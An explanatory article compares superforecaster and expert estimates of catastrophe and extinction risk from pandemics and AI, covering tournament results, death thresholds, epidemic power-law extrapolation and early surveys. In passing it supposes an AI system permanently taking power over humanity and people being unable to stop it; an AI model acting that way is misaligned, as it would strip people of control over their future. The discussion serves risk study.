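# Expert and superforecaster estimates of catastrophic risk from pandemics and from AI

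## What the estimates measure and who makes them

Pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are two of the dangers researchers most often raise when they ask what could kill much or all of humanity within the next hundred years. Since 2008, surveys, forecasting tournaments and expert panels have estimated both risks. Most sources that estimate the two together place AI above pandemics, by a factor ranging from near one to more than thirty, depending on who answers and how many deaths define a catastrophe.

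The same forecasters can rate AI and pandemics as nearly equal risks or as very different ones, depending on the outcome they are asked about. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which included superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier contests. They gave AI a 2.13% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and their separate answers for natural and engineered pathogens add up to 1.8%. For human extinction, Hadshar's summary of the results gives the same group's figures as 0.38% for AI and 0.012% for pathogens.

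Catastrophic risks from pandemics and AI are different from the risks an insurer works with. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives an American's yearly risk of dying in a flood as 1 in 8 million, a frequency that anyone can check against the records. For an event without precedent, a probability can only express how strongly someone believes it will happen, given the available evidence. Pandemics fall between these two cases, because centuries of epidemics supply a base rate (how often such things have happened before) that a forecaster can start from and adjust. AI catastrophe has no base rate. Someone who gives 2% to each risk has therefore reached the two numbers in quite different ways, and there is little reason to expect them to be wrong by the same amount.

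### How many deaths count

The XPT's organizers defined "catastrophe" as the death of at least 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, and most later work keeps that threshold. They defined "extinction" as a fall of the human population below 5,000, so that the answer would not depend on whether a few people survived. Other questions use much lower thresholds. The table shows where the two best-known modern pandemics fall on this scale, assuming a current population of 8.2 billion.

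| Threshold | Deaths needed today | Did COVID-19 reach it? | Did the 1918 influenza reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 100,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 1% of humanity | 82 million | No, about a third of 1% | Probably, at 1% to 5.5% |
| 10% of humanity (catastrophe) | 820 million | No | No |
| Extinction | All but 5,000 people | No | No |
| Existential catastrophe | No fixed number | No | No |

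For COVID-19, the table uses an estimate of 27 million deaths cited by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Governments have confirmed only about 7 million, but using that figure would not change any of the answers. Estimates for the 1918 pandemic, the worst of the past century, range from roughly 17 million to 100 million deaths in a population of about 1.8 billion. Even the highest estimate is little more than half the share of the population that would have to die to meet the forecasters' definition of a catastrophe. COVID-19 would have had to kill about thirty times as many people as it did to meet that definition.

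The threshold for a "catastrophe" varies between sources. *Extinction of the human species*, a survey of the field, notes that Bostrom and Ćirković, two scholars of large-scale risk, proposed calling any event that kills 10 million people or does $10 trillion of damage a global catastrophe. COVID-19 meets that definition. Some questions about AI use an even lower threshold. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), an AI-driven event counted as major harm if it killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion of damage. A high probability for an event of that size is not evidence about a catastrophe in the 10% sense.

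"Existential catastrophe" is a broader category than extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose 2020 book *The Precipice* made the term common, defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, a collapse from which civilization never recovers, and a permanent loss of control over the future that leaves billions of people alive. The distinction probably matters more for AI than for disease, because it is easier to describe an AI system that permanently takes power without killing everyone than a pandemic that permanently ruins humanity's prospects while sparing most people.

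The choice of threshold also explains much of why the ratio between the two risks varies so much. Dividing the superforecasters' median for extinction by their median for catastrophe implies that about one AI catastrophe in six would end in extinction, against one pathogen catastrophe in 150. The division is crude, since a ratio of medians need not match any single person's view. Still, it suggests that these forecasters see the two dangers as similar in their risk of catastrophe but quite different in their risk of extinction. In nearly any epidemic they can imagine, some people survive through immunity, isolation or luck. Fewer of the forecasters seem to trust those protections against an AI adversary that can plan.

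### Natural, engineered and human-caused epidemics

The XPT had separate questions about natural pathogens and engineered ones, whose genes someone has deliberately altered. One reason to separate them is that history provides a base rate for natural epidemics but almost none for engineered ones. Another is that engineering might remove a limit on how bad an epidemic can get. *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, published by 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice on large global problems, points out that evolution favors pathogens that reproduce well, not necessarily those that do the most damage to their hosts. A designer could aim for damage directly, but the XPT's participants disagreed about how hard it would be to build a virus that is both deadly and contagious enough.

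A human-caused epidemic is one that starts when people release a pathogen, by accident or on purpose. The pathogen itself can be natural or engineered. If smallpox escaped from a freezer, for example, the epidemic would be human-caused even though the virus is natural. Engineering a pathogen doesn't imply malice either. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* notes that a dangerous strain made for research could escape through a failure of laboratory safety.

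Adding a forecast for natural pathogens to one for engineered pathogens gives a rough total for disease. Adding a forecast for natural pathogens to one for human-caused epidemics would count escaped smallpox twice, because smallpox is a natural pathogen and humans would have caused the epidemic. Adding pandemic and AI forecasts can likewise double-count an epidemic that somebody designs with an AI system's help, because it could belong under either risk.

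Sometimes nobody can tell how an outbreak started, as with COVID-19. Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* how the XPT's question on laboratory escapes handles such cases. A panel of experts will judge each outbreak that kills at least 1,000 people, and if the panel thinks there is a 30% chance that the outbreak came from a laboratory, it counts as 0.3 of an event.

### Superforecasters and domain experts

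The label "superforecaster" comes from four geopolitical forecasting tournaments that IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Five university teams competed, answering questions such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. Mellers and colleagues belonged to the Good Judgment Project, which won every year. The measure of success was the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not.

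At the end of each year, the project selected the top 2% of its forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in teams with one another. They stayed accurate across hundreds of questions instead of falling back toward the average the following year, as they would be expected to if their scores had come from luck. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, a 2015 paper, attributes their accuracy to ability, practice, motivation and the stimulation of working with one another, so superforecasters are partly found and partly developed. Forecasters can now also earn the title through the company Good Judgment Inc, which runs open tournaments and certifies a small number of the most accurate entrants, as Reynolds explains in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

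The "superforecaster" label is evidence of skill on short-run questions, mostly about politics and economics, where the odds are seldom extreme. It is much weaker evidence of skill with tiny probabilities, partly because of the scoring rule. When an event does not happen, a forecast of 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.01% gets 0.00000001. That difference is tiny compared with the errors everyone makes on everyday questions, so two people whose estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of 100 could have nearly identical records. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director conceded that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

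"Domain expert" is a looser term, meaning a participant whom the organizers chose for knowledge of the risk. Each study set its own criteria. The XPT recruited 14 biorisk experts through advertising and outreach to university departments, laboratories and organizations working on existential risk. Eight were graduate students and one was a professor. Only seven of the 14 answered the closing survey that supplies the experts' figures for pathogen catastrophe and extinction, and Williams warns against treating the group as representative of the field.

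A later study of human-caused epidemics, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, had better-qualified experts. Of the 46, 78% held doctorates and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The largest standing group for AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the same institute began in 2025. Its more than 330 experts include computer scientists and people from AI companies, but also economists and policy specialists, who may know a lot about AI's economic effects but little about how it might kill people.

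Tables that compare "domain experts" on AI with "domain experts" on pandemics usually compare two different groups of people. In the XPT, 30 AI experts estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe, and seven biorisk experts estimated the risk from pathogens. A gap between their estimates may reflect a difference in the risks, or a difference in the kind of people who enter each field and agree to spend months on a tournament about catastrophic risk. The superforecasters' estimates avoid this problem because largely the same people estimated both risks.

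### Why the median

To combine a group's answers into one figure, researchers in this field nearly always report the median, the middle answer when all of them are put in order, because a single extreme answer can greatly change the mean. In an invented example, five people put the chance of extinction at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 30%. The median is 0.5%. The mean is 6.3%, which is almost entirely due to the 30% answer and is not close to any of the five answers.

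Some evidence from ordinary forecasting questions suggests that the median is also more accurate. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, compares the median with the mean on a public set of questions. For superforecasters, the median was slightly more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.1110 against 0.1123 for the mean. The gap was larger for members of the public, whose answers include more outliers, at 0.1450 against 0.1586. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that, on the XPT's own short-run questions, taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual participants. It is unclear whether any of this applies to very small probabilities, and other ways of averaging can give much higher figures.

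A median also doesn't show how much experts disagree. It can be 5% even if hardly any of them estimate 5%. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

### Yearly and cumulative chances

Some estimates cover a single year and others everything up to 2100. Converting between them takes one line of algebra. If an event has the same chance *p* of happening every year, the chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *N* years in a row is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that it happens at least once is whatever remains:

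P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Based on history, the XPT's teams most often estimated the frequency of an epidemic that kills more than 1% of humanity at 0.3% to 0.35% a year. At 0.3% a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in the 74 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100 is about 20% (1 − 0.997^74). Multiplying 0.3% by 74 gives 22%, which is slightly too high because it counts a future with two such epidemics twice.

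A cumulative probability P over N years converts to an annual probability p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/N). The XPT's biorisk experts gave a median estimate of 3% for a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen by 2100, which was 78 years away when they answered. That is about 0.04% a year, or 1 in 2,500. An estimate of 0.3% a year is therefore nearly eight times as high, even though 3% looks like the larger number.

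All of this holds only if the yearly chance stays constant. That is a tolerable simplification for natural epidemics, although vaccines lower the rate and air travel may raise it. It fits AI poorly. The XPT superforecasters' medians for AI catastrophe, 0.01% by 2030 and 0.73% by 2050, imply a chance of about 0.001% a year before 2030 and about 0.036% a year over the next two decades, which is roughly thirty times as high.

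The same caution applies to the estimate from the 46 biosecurity experts. Their median probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was also 0.3% a year, which the formula would convert to 20% by 2100. But the question covered only 2028, and the experts expected the yearly risk to rise if AI systems became good enough at virology.

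## What the record of past epidemics implies for this century

Historians have recorded hundreds of epidemics, so researchers can estimate the risk from natural pathogens partly by counting. Some fit a curve to the sizes of past epidemics, and others use the record to simulate future ones. Both methods put the chance of a pandemic about as deadly as COVID-19 at around 2% or 3% a year. Estimates of the chance that a pandemic will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 range from about 0.1% to 9%, depending mostly on how researchers extend the curve beyond the epidemics they have data for.

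### Four centuries of epidemics

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, collected records of 476 epidemics since 1600. They fitted their curve only to the 395 that occurred by 1945, because vaccines and effective treatments cut short many later ones. They also left out diseases that are still spreading, such as HIV and malaria. They had both a death toll and a duration for only 182 of the 395. They knew that another 108 had each killed fewer than 10,000 people, and they had only the dates for the remaining 105.

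Epidemics can be ranked by "intensity", meaning deaths per year as a share of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed an estimated 5.7 people per thousand per year, and COVID-19 killed 0.33 per thousand per year in its first 72 weeks. Because intensity is a yearly rate, a slow epidemic can kill a great many people and still rank low.

The yearly risk of an extreme epidemic depends partly on the chance that an epidemic, once it starts, reaches a given intensity *i*. Marani and colleagues' fitted curve puts that chance at

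H(i) = 0.38 × [1 + 1.40 × (i − 0.001) / 0.0113]^(−0.71)

where *i* is in deaths per thousand people per year, and 0.38 is the share of epidemics above the smallest intensity they modeled. For the intensity of the 1918 influenza, H is about 0.35%, or one epidemic in 280.

The yearly risk also depends on how many epidemics start. If *n* start in a year, the chance that none of them reaches intensity *i* is (1 − H)^n. The number per year has varied ninefold since 1600, so a single average for the whole period would mislead. To estimate today's risk, Marani and colleagues used the count from 2000 to 2019 and found that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza should occur about once every 400 years. For 1918, when epidemics started more often, the same calculation gives once every 91 years.

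An epidemic as intense as COVID-19 actually was should come about once in 59 years, which is a 1.7% chance each year and an 82% chance of at least one in a 100-year lifetime. The paper's headline figure of 38% is the lifetime chance of an epidemic eight times as intense, although Marani and colleagues describe it in their summary as the chance of a pandemic similar to COVID-19. They multiplied COVID-19's intensity because they reasoned that lockdowns and contact tracing had prevented many deaths, and they chose eight because it was the top of the range that modelers had estimated for some countries. An epidemic that intense comes about once in 209 years. They add that the 38% could double to 76% if new diseases start to emerge three times as often, which they consider consistent with recent trends.

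### Simulated pandemics

Insurers have the same shortage of data for earthquakes and hurricanes, so they simulate many more disasters than history contains. *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, 2023), published by the Center for Global Development, a think tank, applies this method to disease. The researchers simulated 100,000 versions of "next year". For each simulated outbreak, they drew the starting values at random from distributions based partly on past outbreaks, then let the disease spread through a model of the world that includes travel, medical technology and public health measures. The share of simulated years in which a pandemic kills at least 25 million people is the yearly probability of such a pandemic.

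The table gives their results for respiratory viruses, which account for nearly all the deaths in the model. The last column extends the yearly figures using the formula from the previous section.

| Deaths | In one year | In 10 years | In 25 years | By 2100, at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million or more | 6.3% | 48% | 80% | 99% |
| 10 million or more | 4.2% | 35% | 66% | 96% |
| 25 million or more | 2.6% | 23% | 48% | 86% |
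| 100 million or more | 0.6% | 5.8% | 14% | 36% |

*Global health 2050*, the report of the Lancet Commission on Investing in Health by Jamison, Summers and colleagues (2024), also gives the 23% figure, as "almost a one in four chance". The Commission took its figures from the same model, so this isn't independent confirmation. The version that Madhav and colleagues published as a book chapter in 2025 still puts the yearly chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 at 2% to 3%. That range fits a toll of about 25 million, close to estimates of COVID-19's actual death toll. At one point Madhav and colleagues apply the range to the 6.5 million deaths that governments had reported by the end of 2022, but their own results give 4.5% a year for pandemics that kill more than 8 million.

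Madhav and colleagues call their estimates a lower bound. They left out bacteria, insect-borne diseases, pathogens unknown to science, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. They also held the risk constant, although they think it is rising. Their error bars are narrow but reflect only random variation among simulated years. The error could be much larger if the model is structured wrongly, which they say matters most for the worst pandemics. A disaster on that scale might provoke a drastic response that saves many lives, or cause society to collapse.

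Their published results also stop well short of a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, which would be 780 million people. A pandemic that the model produces once in 1,000 years kills 220 million, or 2.8% of the 7.8 billion people in the simulation.

### From observed epidemics to a tenth of humanity

Nearly every estimate for a natural catastrophe involves extrapolation, and the result depends on the shape of the distribution's tail, which covers the rarest and largest events. Human height has a thin tail because people over two meters tall are uncommon and nobody is four meters tall. Epidemics have a heavy tail, in which the largest events are many times the size of the typical one. In the simulations, the 1.4% of outbreaks that kill more than 50 million people account for 68% of all deaths.

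The simplest heavy-tailed distribution is a power law. Above some minimum size *u*, the share of epidemics that exceed size *x* is

S(x) = (u / x)^α

The exponent α measures how quickly epidemics become rarer as their size increases. Epidemics ten times as large occur 1/10^α as often, whatever the starting size. This allows researchers to extrapolate. If they know how often epidemics kill 1% of humanity, they need only α to work out how often epidemics kill 10%.

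The XPT's teams most often started from a historical rate of 0.3% a year for epidemics that kill more than 1% of humanity. Marani and colleagues' curve has an exponent of 0.71 at high intensities, so epidemics ten times as intense should be about a fifth as common (10^0.71 ≈ 5). The rate for epidemics that kill more than 10% of humanity would then be 0.06% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the 74 years to the end of 2100 is 4%.

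Other datasets give different exponents. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied epidemics over the past 2,500 years and concluded that the tail is so heavy that the distribution has no finite average. The average of a growing list of epidemics would never settle, because eventually a new one would be far larger than all those before it. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalyzed the same 72 epidemics and got an exponent of 0.35 when measuring deaths as a share of world population. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) reports a much higher exponent, 1.05, for outbreaks between 1960 and 2015.

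Madhav and colleagues' simulations don't follow a single power law, but between 110 million and 220 million deaths, the frequency falls by a factor of five, which corresponds to an exponent of about 2.3. The table applies all four exponents to the same starting rate of 0.3% a year.

| Exponent | Source | Chance per year of an epidemic that kills 10% | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | Corral, epidemics since 429 BC | 0.13% | 9% |
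| 0.71 | Marani and colleagues, 1600 to 1945 | 0.06% | 4% |
| 1.05 | *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*, 1960 to 2015 | 0.03% | 2% |
| 2.3 | Madhav and colleagues, simulations | 0.0015% | 0.1% |

These calculations are rough because they apply Marani and colleagues' exponent, which describes intensity, to total deaths. Using each group's own frequencies instead of the common starting rate narrows the gap a little. Marani and colleagues' curve then gives a 2.4% chance by 2100 of an epidemic that kills a tenth of humanity within a year, and the simulations give 0.4%. The superforecasters' total of 1.8% for natural and engineered pathogens lies within this range, but so would almost any figure a forecaster might plausibly give.

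A power law may not be the right curve. Corral found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of an epidemic's size follows a bell curve, fits the same data at least as well. When he simulated sets of 72 epidemics from a log-normal distribution, he couldn't tell them apart from the real ones. At the 10% threshold, his log-normal fit lowers the 9% in the table only slightly, to about 7%. The choice of curve matters more for larger shares of humanity, because a log-normal tail gets steeper as epidemic size increases, while a power law's tail keeps falling at the same rate on a logarithmic scale.

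The size of the world's population also limits how far anyone can extend the curve. An unlimited power law assigns some probability to epidemics that kill more people than exist, which is why *Moments of undersampled distributions* (2024) calls it absurd to calculate average death tolls from such a law. Cirillo and Taleb bent their curve so that it reaches zero at the total population. This correction is tiny for any epidemic on record and only a few percent for one that kills a tenth of humanity, but it determines the estimate for epidemics that come close to causing extinction.

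#### The choice of period

The exponents in the table get larger as the data get more recent. The worst epidemics may have become rarer relative to small ones, or record-keeping may have improved. Medieval chroniclers noted great plagues but missed minor outbreaks, which makes large epidemics look more common relative to small ones than they were. Corral points out that Cirillo and Taleb's list contains only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, but about one every two years after 2000. The exponents also cover different ranges of death tolls, since the modern study that found an exponent of 1.05 counted outbreaks with as few as 300 deaths, while Corral's power law for absolute death tolls starts at 33,000.

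Corral tested how much the old records matter by repeating his analysis for 1485 to 2000 only. The exponent for absolute deaths fell only from 0.34 to 0.33, even though the shorter period excludes the Black Death. He doesn't find this reassuring, since the newer records could be similarly incomplete.

The oldest records matter a great deal, though, for estimating the frequency of a 10% catastrophe. Two epidemics on Cirillo and Taleb's list killed more than a tenth of humanity. The Plague of Justinian, in 541 and 542, killed between 25 million and 100 million people out of roughly 200 million, and the Black Death killed about 35% of the world's population. The Black Death is the less certain case, because its entry begins in 1331 and, for it to count, a tenth of humanity must have died within five years. Counting two such events since 429 BC gives a 6% chance of another by 2100. Marani and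 colleagues started in 1600, so they had no such event to count and had to rely on the curve.

#### Old death counts

Estimates of the death toll of the 1918 influenza differ by a factor of about five. Marani and colleagues used 32 million. To allow for errors, they refitted their curve 10,000 times, each time randomly changing every epidemic's intensity by up to 50%, and the exponent changed little. But a 50% increase raises the 1918 toll only to 48 million, and some estimates go as high as 100 million. If the highest figure is right, their fitted curve implies that an epidemic as bad as the 1918 influenza occurs roughly once in 900 years instead of once in 400.

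For older epidemics, it also matters whether we count deaths or the share of the population killed. The Black Death killed about 138 million people, which would be 1.7% of humanity today. It killed 35% of the population at the time, which would now be 2.9 billion people. Cirillo and Taleb analyzed the data both ways. Corral questions whether a local epidemic like the plague of Athens should be compared with the world's population at all, since the population of Greece might be a better comparison.

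#### Modern medicine

Marani and colleagues' size distribution comes entirely from epidemics that ran their course without effective drugs or vaccines. Applying it to this century assumes that a new pandemic would also run its course without them. COVID-19 is some evidence against that assumption, since effective vaccines arrived in under a year. But millions of people had already died by then, and a faster-spreading or deadlier virus would leave less time.

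The 1918 influenza strongly affects other estimates too. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks*, a critique of the case for spending much more on pandemic prevention, examines Bernstein and colleagues' estimate that outbreaks killed an average of 3.3 million people a year. The paper notes that including the 1918 influenza raised that average almost tenfold, and that the epidemic happened before antibiotics. Many of its victims died of bacterial pneumonia, which doctors can now often treat.

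Medicine has improved, but air travel now spreads a new virus around the world before anyone has identified it, and people come into contact with wild and farmed animals in more places. Marani and colleagues expect such changes to raise the rate at which new diseases emerge. The simulations are probably the best attempt to include both medical progress and these added risks, and they give the lowest chance of a 10% catastrophe. That is modest evidence that medicine and public health measures make the worst pandemics less likely, though the modelers also left out whole classes of pathogen.

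### What humanity's survival rules out

No recorded epidemic has come close to causing human extinction, so a curve fitted to death tolls is a poor guide to that risk. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, started instead from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a high chance of wiping out humanity each year, we would be very unlikely to have survived this long.

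If the yearly rate of extinction from all natural causes is a constant μ, the chance of surviving for *t* years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the authors consider any higher rate almost ruled out. At 1 in 87,000, the chance of lasting that long is 10%, and they say with "modest confidence" that the true rate is lower. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers that bound to 1 in 870,000.

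Over the rest of this century, these rates come to 0.5%, 0.09% and 0.009%. They cover asteroids and volcanoes as well as disease. The XPT superforecasters' median for extinction from pathogens, 0.012%, is close to the lowest of the three, even though it includes engineered pathogens.

The argument limits only the risk of extinction. Our ancestors could have lost a tenth of their population many times and still left descendants. In a 2021 conference abstract, Marani and colleagues estimated that pandemics that kill most of the world's population now occur more often than once in 12,000 years. That rate would exceed even the loosest upper bound on the extinction rate. The two estimates are compatible if some people survive such a pandemic, or if present conditions make one more likely than it was for most of prehistory.

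#### The observer-selection objection

Any species that can study its own past has survived so far, whether it was safe or merely lucky, so perhaps its survival is no evidence about its risk of extinction. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas quotes a strong version of this argument from Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, who wrote that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to extinguish humanity.

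Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that the length of the record is still evidence about the risk of natural extinction. Suppose natural disasters typically wiped out species like ours within 1,000 years, and developing science usually took a million. A few species would develop science anyway, by luck, but nearly all of them would do so early, before a disaster killed them. Their scientists would therefore find that their species had existed for only about 1,000 years. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, which is hard to explain if the risk was that high.

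To test the effect of the bias, they modeled the arrival of scientific observers in several ways. When it depends on a single chance event, correcting for the bias raises the bound at the strictest confidence level from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000 at most, and the bounds at looser levels by less than a factor of two. The reply fails only if science can almost never arrive early, for example if it always takes close to 200,000 years. Every scientist would then see a long record, however dangerous the world. The researchers find such a fixed schedule implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before similar behavior became widespread in Europe, which suggests that the timing could have been quite different.

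They also checked their bounds against evidence that the bias should affect much less, such as the fossil record of other species. The highest estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year, well below the bounds based on 200,000 years of survival. Thomas argues that the bias doesn't exist. Even if it does, the models and the fossils together are fairly strong evidence that observer selection hasn't hidden a high natural extinction rate.

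#### Manheim's case for greater uncertainty

A more serious difficulty is that the risk may have changed. In *Questioning estimates of natural pandemic risk*, Manheim (2018) criticizes earlier analysts for inferring that enormous natural pandemics must be rare because the historical record contains almost none. He argues that they overlooked selection biases in the data and the possibility that the underlying risk changes over time. He concludes that the probability is more uncertain than either the record or those analyses suggest, and that natural pandemics may deserve more attention relative to artificial ones than they have received.

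More uncertainty about a very small risk often means a higher estimate. For example, a forecaster might be sure that the yearly chance of some disaster is 1 in a million, until a critic persuades her that there is a 10% chance it is really 1 in 10,000. Her overall estimate then rises to about 1 in 92,000, roughly eleven times what it was, although she still thinks 1 in a million is probably right.

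For most of prehistory, people lived in small, scattered groups, and a disease that destroyed one group often had no way to reach the next. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* therefore suggests that natural pandemics could be a significantly larger risk now than earlier in human history. If so, humanity's survival for 200,000 years, mostly in scattered groups, is weaker evidence that it will survive natural pandemics in a century of air travel.

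Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that their bound covers only risks that have stayed constant or declined, and they cite Manheim on travel. But they show that anyone who puts the annual chance of extinction from natural disease at 1 in 1,000 must also believe that modern life has made extinction at least 14 times as likely, and perhaps 870 times. Travel and crowding could plausibly make a bad pandemic a few times as likely, but it is harder to see how they could make extinction hundreds of times as likely while medicine was improving. Manheim's criticism therefore seems stronger for catastrophe than for extinction.

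### Engineered pathogens and AI

Past epidemics show how quickly a disease can cross the world, how governments react and how long vaccines take, all of which would matter for an engineered pathogen too. They don't show how often someone will release such a pathogen or how deadly it will be. Madhav and colleagues excluded accidents and attacks because modeling them would require information about the abilities of terrorist groups and the safety practices of particular laboratories. Estimates of extinction risk from engineered disease have had to rely on other evidence, such as the laboratory accident rates used in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017).

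Researchers have no record of past AI disasters, ranging from small to very large, that they could use to estimate an exponent and extend a curve to the death of a tenth of humanity. The survival argument doesn't help either, because AI didn't exist for nearly all of the past 200,000 years. Forecasters who disagree about natural pandemics can often trace the gap to an exponent, a death toll or a choice of period, and look for better data. Disagreements about AI are about what future systems will be able to do, what they will aim at and whether people will be able to stop them.

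## Individual estimates and small surveys from 2008 to 2021

Researchers can't estimate AI risk by counting past disasters, and the record of biological attacks is thin, so the first to seek numbers for both risks mostly asked people for their estimates. Between 2008 and 2021, a conference survey, a foundation's report, a book and a forecasting website all produced estimates for pandemics and for AI. In the survey, the book and the website, the estimated probability of extinction or something close to it was about 2 to 11 times as high for AI as for pandemics. The report's range for AI was too wide to rank the two risks. Most of these estimates come from one small circle of researchers, and some reuse earlier ones, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

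### A conference survey and its first reuse

The earliest figures come from an informal survey at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford in July 2008. Participants gave their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Most respondents were academics who studied some catastrophic risk. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) summarizes the survey but doesn't report the number of respondents.

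The median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% from superintelligent AI, 2% from an engineered pandemic and 0.05% from a natural one. For a disaster that killed at least a billion people, about 15% of humanity at the time, the medians were 10% for an engineered pandemic, 5% for a natural one and 5% for AI. The AI figure is the same at both levels, so the typical respondent seems to have thought that an AI capable of killing a billion people would go on to kill everyone. For a natural pandemic, the median estimate was 100 times higher for a billion deaths than for extinction.

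Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, but some people may have skipped a question because they thought the chance was zero. If so, the true medians would be lower. They also warned of the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind. People who attend a conference on global catastrophe probably worry about it more than most of their colleagues.

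The group's estimate of a 60% chance that a natural pandemic would kill at least a million people by 2100 looks too low. COVID-19 passed that toll within 12 years, assuming its origin was natural, and the simulations by Madhav and colleagues put the chance of another such pandemic by 2100 at about 99%. Concerns about particular technologies can also change quickly. Respondents gave weapons made with molecular nanotechnology the same 5% chance of causing extinction as AI, but nanotechnology wasn't among the three man-made dangers that the XPT's organizers asked about 14 years later.

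Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) collected existing estimates instead of running a survey for *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, published by the Global Challenges Foundation. They distinguished two levels of harm over the next 100 years. An "infinite impact" is the end of all human life, or a collapse into great suffering from which civilization never recovers. An "infinite threshold" is damage severe enough to start a chain of events that could end that way. For disease, they seem to have had in mind a pandemic that kills two billion people or more.

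They put the chance of crossing the threshold at 5% for a global pandemic and 1% for synthetic biology, which includes engineered pathogens. The 5% is relatively high, since the historical curves in the previous section give between 0.1% and 9% for a pandemic less than half as deadly. For infinite impact, they estimated 0.0001% for a pandemic and 0.01% for synthetic biology. They reasoned that a pandemic would leave infrastructure and ecosystems intact, so the survivors could rebuild.

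For AI, they gave 0% to 10% at both levels, because they expected that an AI able to cause one outcome could also cause the other. They called the AI figures "guesstimates by interested experts" and noted that only a small group of people, many with a passion for AI, had made any. Their endnotes cite the 2008 survey and a 2013 blog post and its comments as sources for the AI range.

Pamlin and Armstrong also list the 2008 survey among their sources for synthetic biology, but their estimate of 0.01% is 1/200 of the survey's 2% for extinction from an engineered pandemic. They don't explain the difference. They describe all their numbers as placeholders to be replaced using better methods.

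### Three calculations for biological extinction

Two years later, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* estimated the chance of extinction from disease in three ways. The results show how much the estimate depends on the method. The paper doesn't cover AI.

Their first estimate repeats the 2008 survey's medians of 2% for engineered pandemics and 0.05% for natural ones. They thought these figures were probably "highly subjective and unreliable", partly because nobody had tested the respondents' calibration, or how well their stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

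The second estimate starts from laboratory accidents. Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, had studied research that makes viruses more dangerous, and put the chance that an accident in the United States would start a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied the result by four, assuming that a quarter of such research happens in the United States. That gives a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. They assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would destroy humanity or permanently end civilization, so the risk over a century is 0.00016% to 0.008%.

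For the third estimate, they extended a power law, the kind of curve researchers fit to past epidemics, to deaths from terrorism and war. Earlier studies had found an exponent of about 0.5 for chemical and biological terrorism, so the share of attacks that kill more than *x* people is *x*^(−0.5). For five billion deaths:

(5,000,000,000)^(−0.5) ≈ 0.000014

They assumed one attack a year, and that one in ten attacks on this scale would lead to extinction. This gives an extinction risk of 0.00014% a year, or 0.014% a century. For war, they used an exponent of 0.41 and one new war every two years. They assumed that a tenth of the wars that kill five billion people would do so through biological weapons, and that a tenth of those would end in extinction. This gives an extinction risk of 0.005% a century.

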